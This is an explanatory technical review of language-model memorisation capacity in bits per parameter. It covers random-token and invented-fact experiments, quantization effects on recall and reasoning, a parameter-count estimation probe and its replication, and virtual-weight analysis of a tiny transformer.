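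Basareh and colleagues' tests of OLMo-3, a newer architecture, are better evidence for higher capacity. OLMo-3 memorised 6,240 facts, or 68,780 bits, at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of more than 14. OLMo-3 therefore stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it has one embedding table for input and output, or about 2.7 if it has two. Both figures are higher than any that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so two bits per parameter may not hold for every transformer, at least among very small ones.

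### Related facts and computation

All these capacities are for unrelated facts. With related facts, a network could save space by storing the shared part once. Lu and colleagues found that networks often don't learn to do this. They trained models to give a company's registration number from its name and the name from the number. Learning both directions for one set of companies was about as hard as learning one direction for one set and the other direction for a different set. The same happened when they added the difference between two companies' longitudes, which can be calculated from the longitudes themselves. The models did save space when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

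Basareh and colleagues got a more favourable result with facts that could be inferred from one another. In some datasets, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings. In others, one relation followed from the other two, as being someone's grandmother follows from being the mother of a parent. With well-tuned training and at least 360 facts, both kinds of dataset needed a narrower network than unrelated facts did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of what Lu and colleagues found, though their models also had to handle names made of many tokens.

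The capacity used for computation is harder to measure. Recalling a random fact is a lookup, and the number of possible answers determines how many bits it takes. A skill such as judging whether a review is positive has no such known size. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 company facts and 200,000 examples of this task. It recalled fewer facts than a model trained on the facts alone, and it judged reviews slightly less accurately than a model trained only on reviews. The two kinds of learning evidently compete for the same weights, but we can't tell from this experiment how many bits the skill takes up, because the model could also have recalled fewer facts by learning them more slowly.

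## Training on random text: about 3.6 bits per parameter

A language model may predict a sentence from its training data well because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. The invented biographies avoid this ambiguity because their facts are random. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation in a way that applies to any text and separates the two cases. It then uses this definition to measure capacity on random text, which has no patterns to learn.

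### Memorisation as compression

Suppose L(x) is the description length of a text x, and L(x|M) is its description length for someone who already has the trained model M. The model's total memorisation of x is the number of bits it saves:

mem(x) = L(x) − L(x|M).

Some of this saving comes from grammar, spelling and common knowledge, which would help with any similar text. To remove it, Morris and colleagues introduce a reference model R, which stands for the process that produced the data. Unintended memorisation is what M still saves for someone who already has R:

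mem_U(x) = L(x|R) − L(x|R, M).

They call the rest of the total, mem(x) − mem_U(x), generalisation. For example, suppose a passage takes 700 bits without any model, 200 bits with R alone, and 150 bits with either M alone or both models. Total memorisation is then 550 bits, of which 50 are unintended memorisation and 500 are generalisation.

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a text, so in practice the code length under a model's probabilities, −log₂ p(x), has to replace it. Someone with both models can use whichever code is shorter, so the estimate is

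mem_U(x) ≈ max(0, log₂ p_M(x) − log₂ p_R(x)).

The result depends on the reference model R. If R had not been trained on French, M's general ability to predict French text would count as memorisation of every French passage in the training data.

### Random tokens

With random tokens, the best possible prediction without memorization is known exactly. If each token is chosen independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, the best a model can do on unseen text is give each token a probability of 1/2,048, which corresponds to 11 bits per token. A sequence of 64 tokens therefore contains 704 bits, and n sequences contain 704n. If a trained model can encode these sequences in fewer bits, the difference must be information it stored about them during training.

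Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch on increasingly large datasets of such sequences, for a million steps each. A model given few sequences memorised nearly all of their content. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, after which the model memorised less of each sequence on average. The maximum was proportional to the model's size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits, a model with a million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 5,100 complete sequences.

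These models used 16-bit numbers. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers doubled the maximum each parameter could store, but the average amount memorised rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng independently confirmed the figure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). They took a model with 2.2 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia articles, and trained all its weights on random sequences at 32-bit precision. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. In all their runs, they measured less than 0.25 bits of memorisation per unseen random sequence, so the memorisation was specific to the training data. The last doubling of training time still added 2 to 4%, so 3.95 may not be the limit.

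### Ordinary text

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text. While the dataset fit within a model's capacity, the model memorised much of what distinguished each passage. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, unintended memorisation of individual passages fell, and the model began to do better on text it had not seen. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store every passage separately has to save space by storing what they share.

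Large language models are far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is at most about 0.002 bits per token. The model can therefore store very little about the average passage, although it can still memorise particular passages in full, especially if they appeared many times.

Morris and colleagues originally called the shift towards generalisation "grokking," a term for the sudden success on new examples that some networks show long after memorising their training data. They dropped the word from the abstract of *How much can language models memorize?*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

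A network can generalise even when it has enough capacity to memorise its training data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, their training set had 6,328 divisions. Memorising that many arbitrary answers takes about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters by their measurement of capacity. Some models larger than this learned the rule straight away, and only considerably larger ones memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye's explanation is that a network generalises immediately if it can learn the rule faster than it can memorise an equal amount of random data. The model size at which the two took equally long correlated with the size at which grokking began, but did not match it exactly.

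### Why the measurements differ

Song and Ye estimated capacity by the method of Morris and colleagues, but with a single random label for each short input, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment and got slightly less than two bits. The main figures for networks whose weights were all trained are:

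| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 1.7 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Single-token facts, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit training | 3.8 |
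| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit training | 3.95 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 0.8 |

Numerical precision explains little of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained with 16-bit numbers, and doubling the precision in the random-token experiment added only 0.3 bits per parameter.

Longer training raises the figure for any one kind of content, but differences in training length can't explain why facts give a lower figure than random text. Basareh and colleagues blame short training and limited tuning for the results of earlier studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, because with a fixed number of steps, the model sees each item fewer times as the dataset grows. Tan and colleagues' random-text datasets contained at least 8 bits per parameter, or about 25,000 sequences for the full model. After 16,000 steps, the model had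 therefore seen each sequence at most about 330 times, yet it already stored three bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues' GPT-2 models, which were trained on facts, stayed near two bits even with up to 40,000 exposures.

Architecture is also an unlikely explanation, because both main figures come from GPT-2-type models, though it can matter in other comparisons. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights. With about 37,000 added weights, the model stored 3.06 bits per added weight when those weights were in the MLP layers and 2.03 when they were in the attention layers. OLMo-3 also stored more facts per parameter than GPT-2 in Basareh and colleagues' tests.

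Differences in how the bits are counted are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula leaves out grammar, templates and answer lists, but these can't explain much of the gap in large models. The templates and lists stay the same size as the model grows, so they take up a smaller share of its weights, yet the measured figure stayed near two bits per parameter.

Measured capacity also depends on how much of the data the model must recall. Basareh and colleagues required a model to recall every fact, whereas Morris and colleagues took the largest total over all dataset sizes, including datasets that the model memorised only in part. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues with a larger pretrained model, the added weights stored 93% of the content of 1,600 sequences, or 1.91 bits per weight. Given 3,200 sequences, they stored only 54% of the content, but the total rose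 to 2.22 bits per weight. Requiring perfect recall would have given a figure below 1.91.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested the effect of the counting method most directly, by scoring the same models both ways. The biography formula gave about 1.7 bits per parameter for their 16-bit model with 27 million parameters. They then adapted Morris and colleagues' method, comparing how well the models compressed biographies from the training data and biographies of people not in it. This gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for that model and a smaller one.

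At least 0.75 bits per parameter of the higher figure can't be knowledge of these facts, because the researchers chose the number of people so that the names and attributes contained only 2.25 bits per parameter. Counting alone may therefore not explain most of the gap, although it first appears to. Paudel and Sheshappanavar attribute the excess to other information about the individuals and say they cannot settle which measure is better. The excess could also come from overconfidence, because a model that makes confident wrong guesses about people it wasn't trained on compresses their biographies badly, which increases the difference between the two groups without adding any knowledge. Morris and colleagues' random-token figure doesn't have this problem, because they compared the models with the known 11 bits per token.

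The two measures can also differ on whether a model has lost knowledge. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main weights could take only three values. By the biography formula, these models lost more than half of their stored facts late in training, but the compression measure barely changed. Nearly all of the drop in the formula's result came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. They had come to assign extremely high probabilities to wrong months, and the formula subtracts the penalty for such errors from the total for all other facts.

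The remaining possible explanation is the content itself. To recall a birthday, a model has to connect a name to an answer in wording that varies between exposures, whereas to recite a random sequence, it continues a fixed string of tokens whose first few identify the rest. Storing facts in a usable form may therefore take more weights per bit. Basareh and colleagues' results give this idea some support, because their figure for GPT-2 was near two bits per parameter even without varied wording. But content is not the only influence, because Song and Ye got a much lower result on a task that also required connecting a short input to a random answer. None of these studies ran the decisive test, which would be to train the same model in the same way on both facts and random sequences and measure both against a known entropy.

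### Why most of the raw ceiling goes unused

A 16-bit network that stores 3.5 bits per parameter uses 22% of its raw capacity, and a 32-bit network that stores 3.8 bits uses 12%. Part of the reason is the way computers store numbers. The 16-bit format used in these experiments, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the number's rough size (its exponent) and seven for its finer digits. The exponent can describe numbers from about 10^−38 to 10^38, but a network's weights use only a tiny part of that range. If the weights follow a bell curve, the eight exponent bits have an entropy of only about 2.5 bits. Together with the other eight bits, that limits the network to about 10.5 bits per weight, however good its training is.

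Moving from 16 to 32 bits doesn't change the exponent and adds 16 finer digits. The precision test therefore shows that trained networks use almost none of these extra digits. It doesn't explain why they use only about a third of the other 10.5 bits.

One conjecture is that trained networks have to tolerate noise. Training changes the weights in many small, somewhat random steps, so it favours solutions that still work when the weights are slightly off. If neighbouring settings of the weights all give the same answers, they can't encode different datasets. Each weight would hold 3.6 bits if it had about 12 distinguishable values. Its finest digits would then be left over from its random starting value. This fits the precision test and Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rounding finished weights to 8 bits does little harm.

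Fine digits can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks with coarse weights also leave most of their ceiling unused. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models at low precision from the start. With the better of two training schedules, their 27-million-parameter model stored 1.68 bits per parameter at 8-bit precision, 1.23 at 4-bit, 0.90 at 3-bit and 0.41 with three-valued weights. As Allen-Zhu and Li had predicted, training at 4 bits works much better than rounding to 4 bits afterwards. But the model used less than a third of its ceiling at every precision. A three-valued weight, for example, can hold 1.58 bits, about four times what was measured. Coarse weights do not in themselves rule out efficient storage, since the best possible perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 uses 83% of its ceiling.

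Symmetries, such as the freedom to reorder neurons, also waste some of the ceiling, but the known exact ones waste little. The order of neurons in a layer of 1,024 wastes 8,769 bits, which is less than 0.02 bits per weight if each neuron has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights. Attention layers waste more because a change to one matrix can cancel out a change to another. In the worst case, a layer has a single head as wide as the residual stream, and half of its attention weights are redundant. Attention has about a third of the weights in a standard transformer layer, so the loss is at most about a sixth of the layer's weights, whereas more than three quarters of the ceiling is unused. Far more settings of the weights may compute almost the same function, but none of these studies counted them.

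The limits of gradient training have better experimental support. Basareh and colleagues found that training on random batches caused sudden jumps in the loss and made networks appear to need more width. When every step used the whole dataset, much narrower networks could memorise the same facts. Training also took steeply more steps as networks approached the smallest width that worked. Song and Ye found a similar pattern. Memorising random labels took about 37 passes through the data when the labels filled a tenth of a model's measured capacity, and would take about 3,100 passes at half capacity according to their fitted formula.

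A small limitation elsewhere in the network can also keep training from using the weights' full capacity. Tan and colleagues added trainable LoRA weights to a frozen network with random weights, and the LoRA weights stored only 0.71 bits each. The frozen output layer produced such small scores that no token could get a probability above about 2%, so the model could memorize at most half of each token's 11 bits. Adding one trainable number that multiplied all the scores raised storage to 3.23 bits per trainable weight.

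These experiments show that a low measured capacity can come from the training method or from a single badly scaled layer, but not that better training could reach the upper limit. The memorisation networks of Vardi and colleagues use weights with many bits efficiently, but training did not produce them. For ordinary transformers, nobody knows how much more than four bits per parameter the best possible 16-bit weights could store.

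## Existing language models: compressing weights and testing recall

Existing language models were trained on ordinary text, whose information content is unknown, so researchers can only put bounds on how much these models have stored. They can compress a trained model's weights and test which abilities remain, or ask the model about obscure facts and estimate from its answers how much it has stored.

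### How compression sets an upper bound

Post-training quantization stores a finished model's 16-bit weights in fewer bits, without repeating the original training. If a model with W weights keeps some ability at b bits per weight, then bW bits and a short program that runs the network are enough to describe that ability.

A compression method's failure at a given number of bits does not prove that more bits are needed, because a better method might succeed with the same number. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of method at about 2 bits per weight. Scalar quantization rounds each weight separately to one of four values. Vector quantization replaces several weights at once with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. If each of a codebook's 65,536 entries stands for eight weights, a group of eight takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight.

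Vector quantization is more accurate than scalar quantization because its codebook entries don't have to lie on a grid. If weights follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, no 2-bit code can have an average squared error below 0.0625, and the best scalar code has an error of 0.1175. On weights from Llama-3.1-8B, Sukthanker and colleagues measured 0.118 for the best scalar code and 0.080 for a codebook whose entries each represent eight weights.

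This difference decides whether a 2-bit model works at all:

| Model | Test | 16 bits | 4 bits, scalar | 2 bits, scalar | 2 bits, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Question answering | 71.0 | 69.3 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Maths and code | 73.2 | 65.8 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question answering | 73.1 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths and code | 42.9 | 38.0 | 0 | 26.6 |
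| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Question answering | 72.6 | 70.3 | 29.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Maths and code | 61.8 | 66.2 | 0 | 61.8 |

The question-answering score averages seven tests, mostly multiple choice, and guessing alone gives about 29%, so the scalar models in the fifth column score no better than chance. The vector models kept about 90% of the original score, or 82 to 85% of the part above chance. Scalar methods that retrain the model during compression avoided the collapse in tests by Sukthanker and colleagues. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), a scalar method called OmniQuant still gave a working model at 3 bits but collapsed at 2.

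A "2-bit" model takes more than 2 bits per parameter. The best vector method used about 2.26 bits per compressed weight, and the embedding table and output matrix stayed at 16 bits per weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, these two contain about 1.05 billion of the 8 billion parameters and take 17 billion bits, slightly more than the other 7 billion weights take at 2.26 bits each. The upper bound for the whole model is therefore about 33 billion bits, or about 4 bits per parameter.

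Better compression could lower this bound. Quantization methods use a small sample of text to decide which rounding errors matter most, and Phi-4-mini's score on maths and code rose from 12.2 to 37.4 when the sample contained reasoning instead of web pages. Briefly training only the codebook then raised its score on school maths problems from 54.1 to 62.5 and on programming from 20.7 to 36.6. Neither change added any bits, so the 2-bit format could hold skills that the first attempt at compression lost.

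Some parts of a model can be stored at even lower precision with little loss. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) compresses the lookup tables that some language models have for short sequences of tokens. In a DeepSeek model, plain rounding of these tables to 2 bits lowered scores by 0.34 percentage points over 40 tasks, while removing the tables lowered them by 12 points. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the model scored 1.5 points lower with a 1.5-bit code than with a 2-bit code. The method did not compress the rest of the network, so the bound covers only what the tables contribute.

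### Recall and reasoning under compression

Many studies find that compression harms reasoning more than knowledge. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with two common methods. The model kept more than 99% of its score on knowledge tests but only 87% and 81% on reasoning tests. On a set of competition maths problems, its score fell from 30.2 to 22.0 with one method and to 19.8 with the other. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small reasoning model, with losses of about 12% on two sets of maths problems and 1 to 3% on two multiple-choice tests.

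The format of the tests explains part of this gap. The knowledge tests are multiple choice, so a model only has to recognise the right answer and can score points by guessing. When von Rad and colleagues removed half of Llama's weights in a regular pattern, its score on one four-option test fell from 61.4 to 27.6. Guessing would score about 25, but by their measure the model retained 45% of its knowledge. They also suggest that the multiple-choice format is why scores on one difficult science test, which they class as reasoning, fell less than scores on the maths problems.

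Compression appears to harm recall more when questions have no answer options. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B answered 26.0% of PopQA questions correctly. After 2-bit compression, it answered 12.3% with the best method tested, which uses codebooks, and at most 1.9% with three scalar methods. At 2 bits, free recall can therefore fall by about half while multiple-choice scores fall by a tenth, though the two results come from different codebook methods.

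At 4 bits the losses are smaller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Through a Compressed Lens* that 4-bit storage consistently reduced factual recall in three models, with a larger drop in the smaller of two related models, while 8-bit storage did little harm. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports larger losses when the activations are also rounded. In three small models, a standard measure of prediction error rose by 6 to 16%, while recall on two sets of trivia and search questions fell by 10 to 22%.

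It isn't clear whether compression removes obscure facts first. Wang and colleagues found larger losses for relations that the original model knew less well. But on PopQA, Wu and colleagues found that compressed models kept a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones, though this pattern was less consistent on a second dataset. If more of the correct answers about obscure subjects are lucky guesses, the share kept would overstate how much knowledge survives.

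Reasoning can fail even if the model still has the knowledge it needs. An answer that takes 50 steps succeeds 61% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of being right, but only 36% if each has a 98% chance. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit models more often repeated themselves in loops or ran out of space before finishing. In a test by Sukthanker and colleagues, 2-bit storage reduced Qwen3's score on hard maths problems from 72.1 to 40.5. Penalising repeated words while the model wrote its answer raised the 2-bit score to 63.4 and the original model's score to 77.1. This shrank the gap from 31.6 to 13.7 points without changing the weights, so more than half of the gap was not due to missing knowledge.

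Recall also affects reasoning scores. Wang and colleagues asked questions that require recalling one fact and using it to look up a second. Compression reduced recall of the first fact by as much as 30%, and recall of the second by about 4% on average.

Reducing the number of parameters seems to affect recall more than reducing their precision does. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) compares reasoning models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model was much worse at answering questions that required memorised facts, but not clearly worse at combining several facts. Giving both models the relevant documents raised their scores significantly. The two models were trained separately, rather than one being a compressed version of the other, but the result fits the experiments on invented facts, where capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

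### Losses that the tests do not detect

Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its score much. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression, including one 4-bit method, made 22 to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the models must also have started to answer other questions correctly. Compression adds no information about those questions unless the answers happen to be in the small sample of text the method uses, so the new correct answers must mostly be lucky guesses, or facts that the original weights held but the original model failed to produce.

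Damage to a mechanism can also have little effect on the output. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied sentences that mention Mary and John and end with John giving a drink to someone, whom the model should name as "Mary". Some attention heads find the right name and raise its score. In a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers deliberately compressed ten of these heads badly, to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution to Mary's lead over John fell by 1.70 points, but the lead fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the model compensated. Larger models compensated less. When the researchers switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 points, the small model recovered all of it, while a model with 12 billion parameters still lost 0.38.

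Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment by Duan, who rounded a model's weights to 7 bits and used a fixed sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after. Nearly a fifth of the active features degraded, although the model's predictions of ordinary text improved slightly. Compression results therefore put an upper limit on how much information a behaviour needs, but they don't show that every feature or mechanism behind it survived.

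If a model's layers held 3.6 bits of content per weight, as in the random-text experiments, storing them at 2.26 bits per weight would destroy more than a third of that content, however good the method. Nobody knows whether ordinary models hold that much. In models filled with invented facts, Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no measurable capacity left after compressing the weights below 4 bits with the post-training methods they tried. Yet 2-bit models do well on ordinary tests, perhaps because the tests draw on only a small part of what the weights hold, because ordinary knowledge is more redundant than random facts, or because the newer compression methods are better.

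### Whether more training data makes models harder to compress

If training fills a model with information, a model trained on more text should have less room for rounding errors. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) appeared to confirm this. The damage from quantization grew with the amount of training data at every model size tested, and for a given amount of data, larger models suffered less. The paper suggests that this is because more training packs more information into each weight. It also predicts that beyond some point, extra training data would make the quantized model worse.

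*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes most of this effect to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. The researchers compressed hundreds of saved versions of six families of open models, some trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization rose early in training, then stayed nearly constant for about 10 trillion tokens at a fixed learning rate. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

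They then trained a model with 160 million parameters and reduced the learning rate after different amounts of data, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage from 4-bit storage was similar each time. When they repeated the earlier study's experiment with its original learning-rate schedule, the damage again grew with the amount of data. With a different schedule, the damage grew more slowly in one model and stayed about the same in another.

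The total amount of data is therefore not the main reason a model is hard to compress. Sensitivity to rounding also can't measure how much a model has stored. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link this sensitivity to how steeply the loss rises around the final weights. They found that the average of several trained versions of a model was often easier to compress than any single version.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

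*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li first posted in April 2026, uses 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty to estimate the size of closed models. Typical questions ask when an institution was founded, or what a computer scientist works on, with a paper or colleague as evidence. Six reference models of increasing size define the levels. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

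The revised version drops 89 ambiguous questions and averages the share of correct answers over the seven levels. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rise by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and the line explains 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction band extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

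For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters used per token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts also store facts, but part of the difference arises because the tested models vary little in how many parameters they use per token.

Each 4.8-point increase in score doubles the estimated size, so small differences in score change the estimate a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make it more than 20 times smaller according to the line. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15% for the earlier model, so refusals probably account for most of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it could reason before answering, so the two size estimates for the same weights differ by a factor of twelve.

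The estimates for the largest closed models are the least reliable because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line extends beyond most of its data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six reference models, is closed, and its score is inflated because its correct answers define the sixth level. The method also assumes that all developers train on similar text.

Scoring choices affect the estimates even more. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a replication by two researchers, found that the first version's code replaced negative scores for a level with zero, although the paper said it did not. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, and small models often guess wrongly, so replacing negative scores with zero raised small models' scores. This made the fitted line too flat, so it overestimated the size of high-scoring models. When the researchers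 corrected this and removed 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with an uncertainty band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion. In his reply to the replication, Li listed estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring choices and fitting data, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

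A more robust result is that recall at a given size has hardly improved over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score rose by 0.13 points a month after allowing for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparable gain on a difficult science test that depends more on reasoning was about 2 points a month. The replication found the same lack of improvement in recall in every variation tested. Developers have evidently found ways to get more reasoning from each parameter, but not more recall of obscure facts.

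This is what we would expect if each parameter had a fixed capacity, but it doesn't measure that capacity. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong answer. Either the fact was missing from the training data, or the model had too little memory to keep it. Recall scores combine the two. In Li's data, models were much more likely to recall facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had many readers, presumably because those facts appeared more often in training.

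The 1,400 answers also contain very little information. At about 9 bits each, roughly what it takes to specify a founding year, they total 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. To estimate a model's total knowledge, researchers would need to draw questions at random from a known collection of facts. If a model recalled 10% of a random sample from a billion independent facts worth 10 bits each, it would hold about a billion bits from that collection. The estimate would still leave out everything else the model had learned, including how to understand the questions.

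## Networks rewritten as connections between features

The capacity measurements count bits but don't count the parts of the network that hold them. To count parts, researchers have to choose one kind, list every instance of it in a trained network, and find out which instances matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for virtual weights, the direct connections that come from multiplying a network's matrices together. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic list about 331 million virtual weights in a language model with 2.9 million parameters. They estimate that tens of millions of these virtual weights help the model predict text.

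### 331 million connections from 2.9 million weights

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. It lacks the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. Their transcoder has 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder makes some errors, so they add a correction to the output scores at every token to make the rewritten model's predictions match the original's exactly.

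Each input is a token at a position in the text, and both the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions have their own connections. That makes 5,120 starting points. The virtual weights belong to six families:

| Connection | Size of the table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
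| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to output score, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| How much one token or position attends to another | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The last three families have a separate table for each attention head. The total is 331,350,016, or about 115 virtual weights for every parameter.

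The family of virtual weights that connects features to output scores shows where the expansion comes from. When a feature is active, it adds a vector of 256 numbers to the residual stream. Each possible next token also has a 256-number vector, which the model uses to compute the token's score from the stream. The virtual weight between a feature and a token is the dot product of their vectors. With 4,096 features and 4,096 tokens, the table of these weights has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million entries, but 2 × 4,096 × 256 = 2.1 million numbers determine all of them.

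The table therefore has rank 256, compared with rank one for the multiplication table in the counting argument. Normally, 256 of its rows and 256 of its columns are enough to determine the other 14.7 million entries.

Half of those 2.1 million numbers are in the model's output matrix, and the other half are in the transcoder. All six families together depend on about 4.5 million numbers, including 2.1 million from the transcoder. The joint description length of the 331 million virtual weights is therefore at most the length of those 4.5 million numbers plus short instructions for multiplying them.

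### What counts as an interference weight

Many of these connections may serve no purpose, because they all pass through 256 dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such connections in networks where they knew which connections the task required. They describe the work as very preliminary.

Their first network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature should affect only its own output, so an ideal table of virtual weights would have 100 ones on its diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. In the trained network, many of the entries off the diagonal were not zero. The researchers trained a second copy from a different random start. The 100 required connections were clearly positive in both copies, but the other virtual weights in the first copy were unrelated to those in the second.

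Size alone was a fairly good guide to which connections that network required, because the required connections were also the largest. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the task mixes features in small groups. The task requires about 200 connections, the network has about 4,200 parameters, and the table of virtual weights has 16,384 entries. Required and unwanted connections overlap in size, so no size cutoff separates them. Since the task requires far fewer connections than the network has parameters, this experiment can't show whether a network could have more useful connections than parameters.

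There are two main ways to define an interference weight. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight's actual value and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if training could adjust every virtual weight separately. In the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss.

The definitions can give different results. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.7 and an ideal value of 1. Removing it raises the loss, so it is useful by the loss test, but by the ideal-value test it contains −0.3 of interference. A useful connection that the network never learned would also count as interference by the ideal-value test, because its weight of 0 differs from its ideal value.

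The loss test can go wrong when connections cancel each other out. For example, two features might always occur together, with one raising an output by 0.3 and the other lowering it by 0.3. Removing only one connection shifts the output by 0.3 and may raise the loss, so both look useful even though removing both would change nothing.

Turner and colleagues used the loss test for their language model, where nobody knows the ideal values. A virtual weight can pass this test by compensating for interference elsewhere, so their counts may include such weights.

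### Effectiveness and helpfulness

They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a).

Here a is the list of amounts that the virtual weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Varₚ(a) is their variance, with each token weighted by its predicted probability p. A virtual weight that raised every score equally would have an effectiveness of zero, because it would not change the probabilities. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the virtual weight, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

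A virtual weight of size w that leads to a single token's score contributes ½w²p(1 − p) nats when its source is fully active, where p is the token's probability. With w = 1, this is 0.125 nats if p is ½, but only 0.00005 nats if p is 1 in 10,000. A large virtual weight can therefore have little effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

If the virtual weight leads to a feature, the calculation must also check whether removing the weight would switch that feature on or off. Otherwise, a strong negative weight that keeps a feature off would seem to have no effect. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight in one pass over about 537 million tokens of text.

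Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the virtual weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. For a virtual weight that adds w to the score of one token with probability p, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w)))

if a different token comes next, and by this amount plus w if the token itself comes next. With w = 1 and p = 0.2, removal lowers the loss by 0.135 nats when the token is wrong and raises it by 0.865 nats when the token is right. The virtual weight is therefore helpful if the token is right more than 13.5% of the time.

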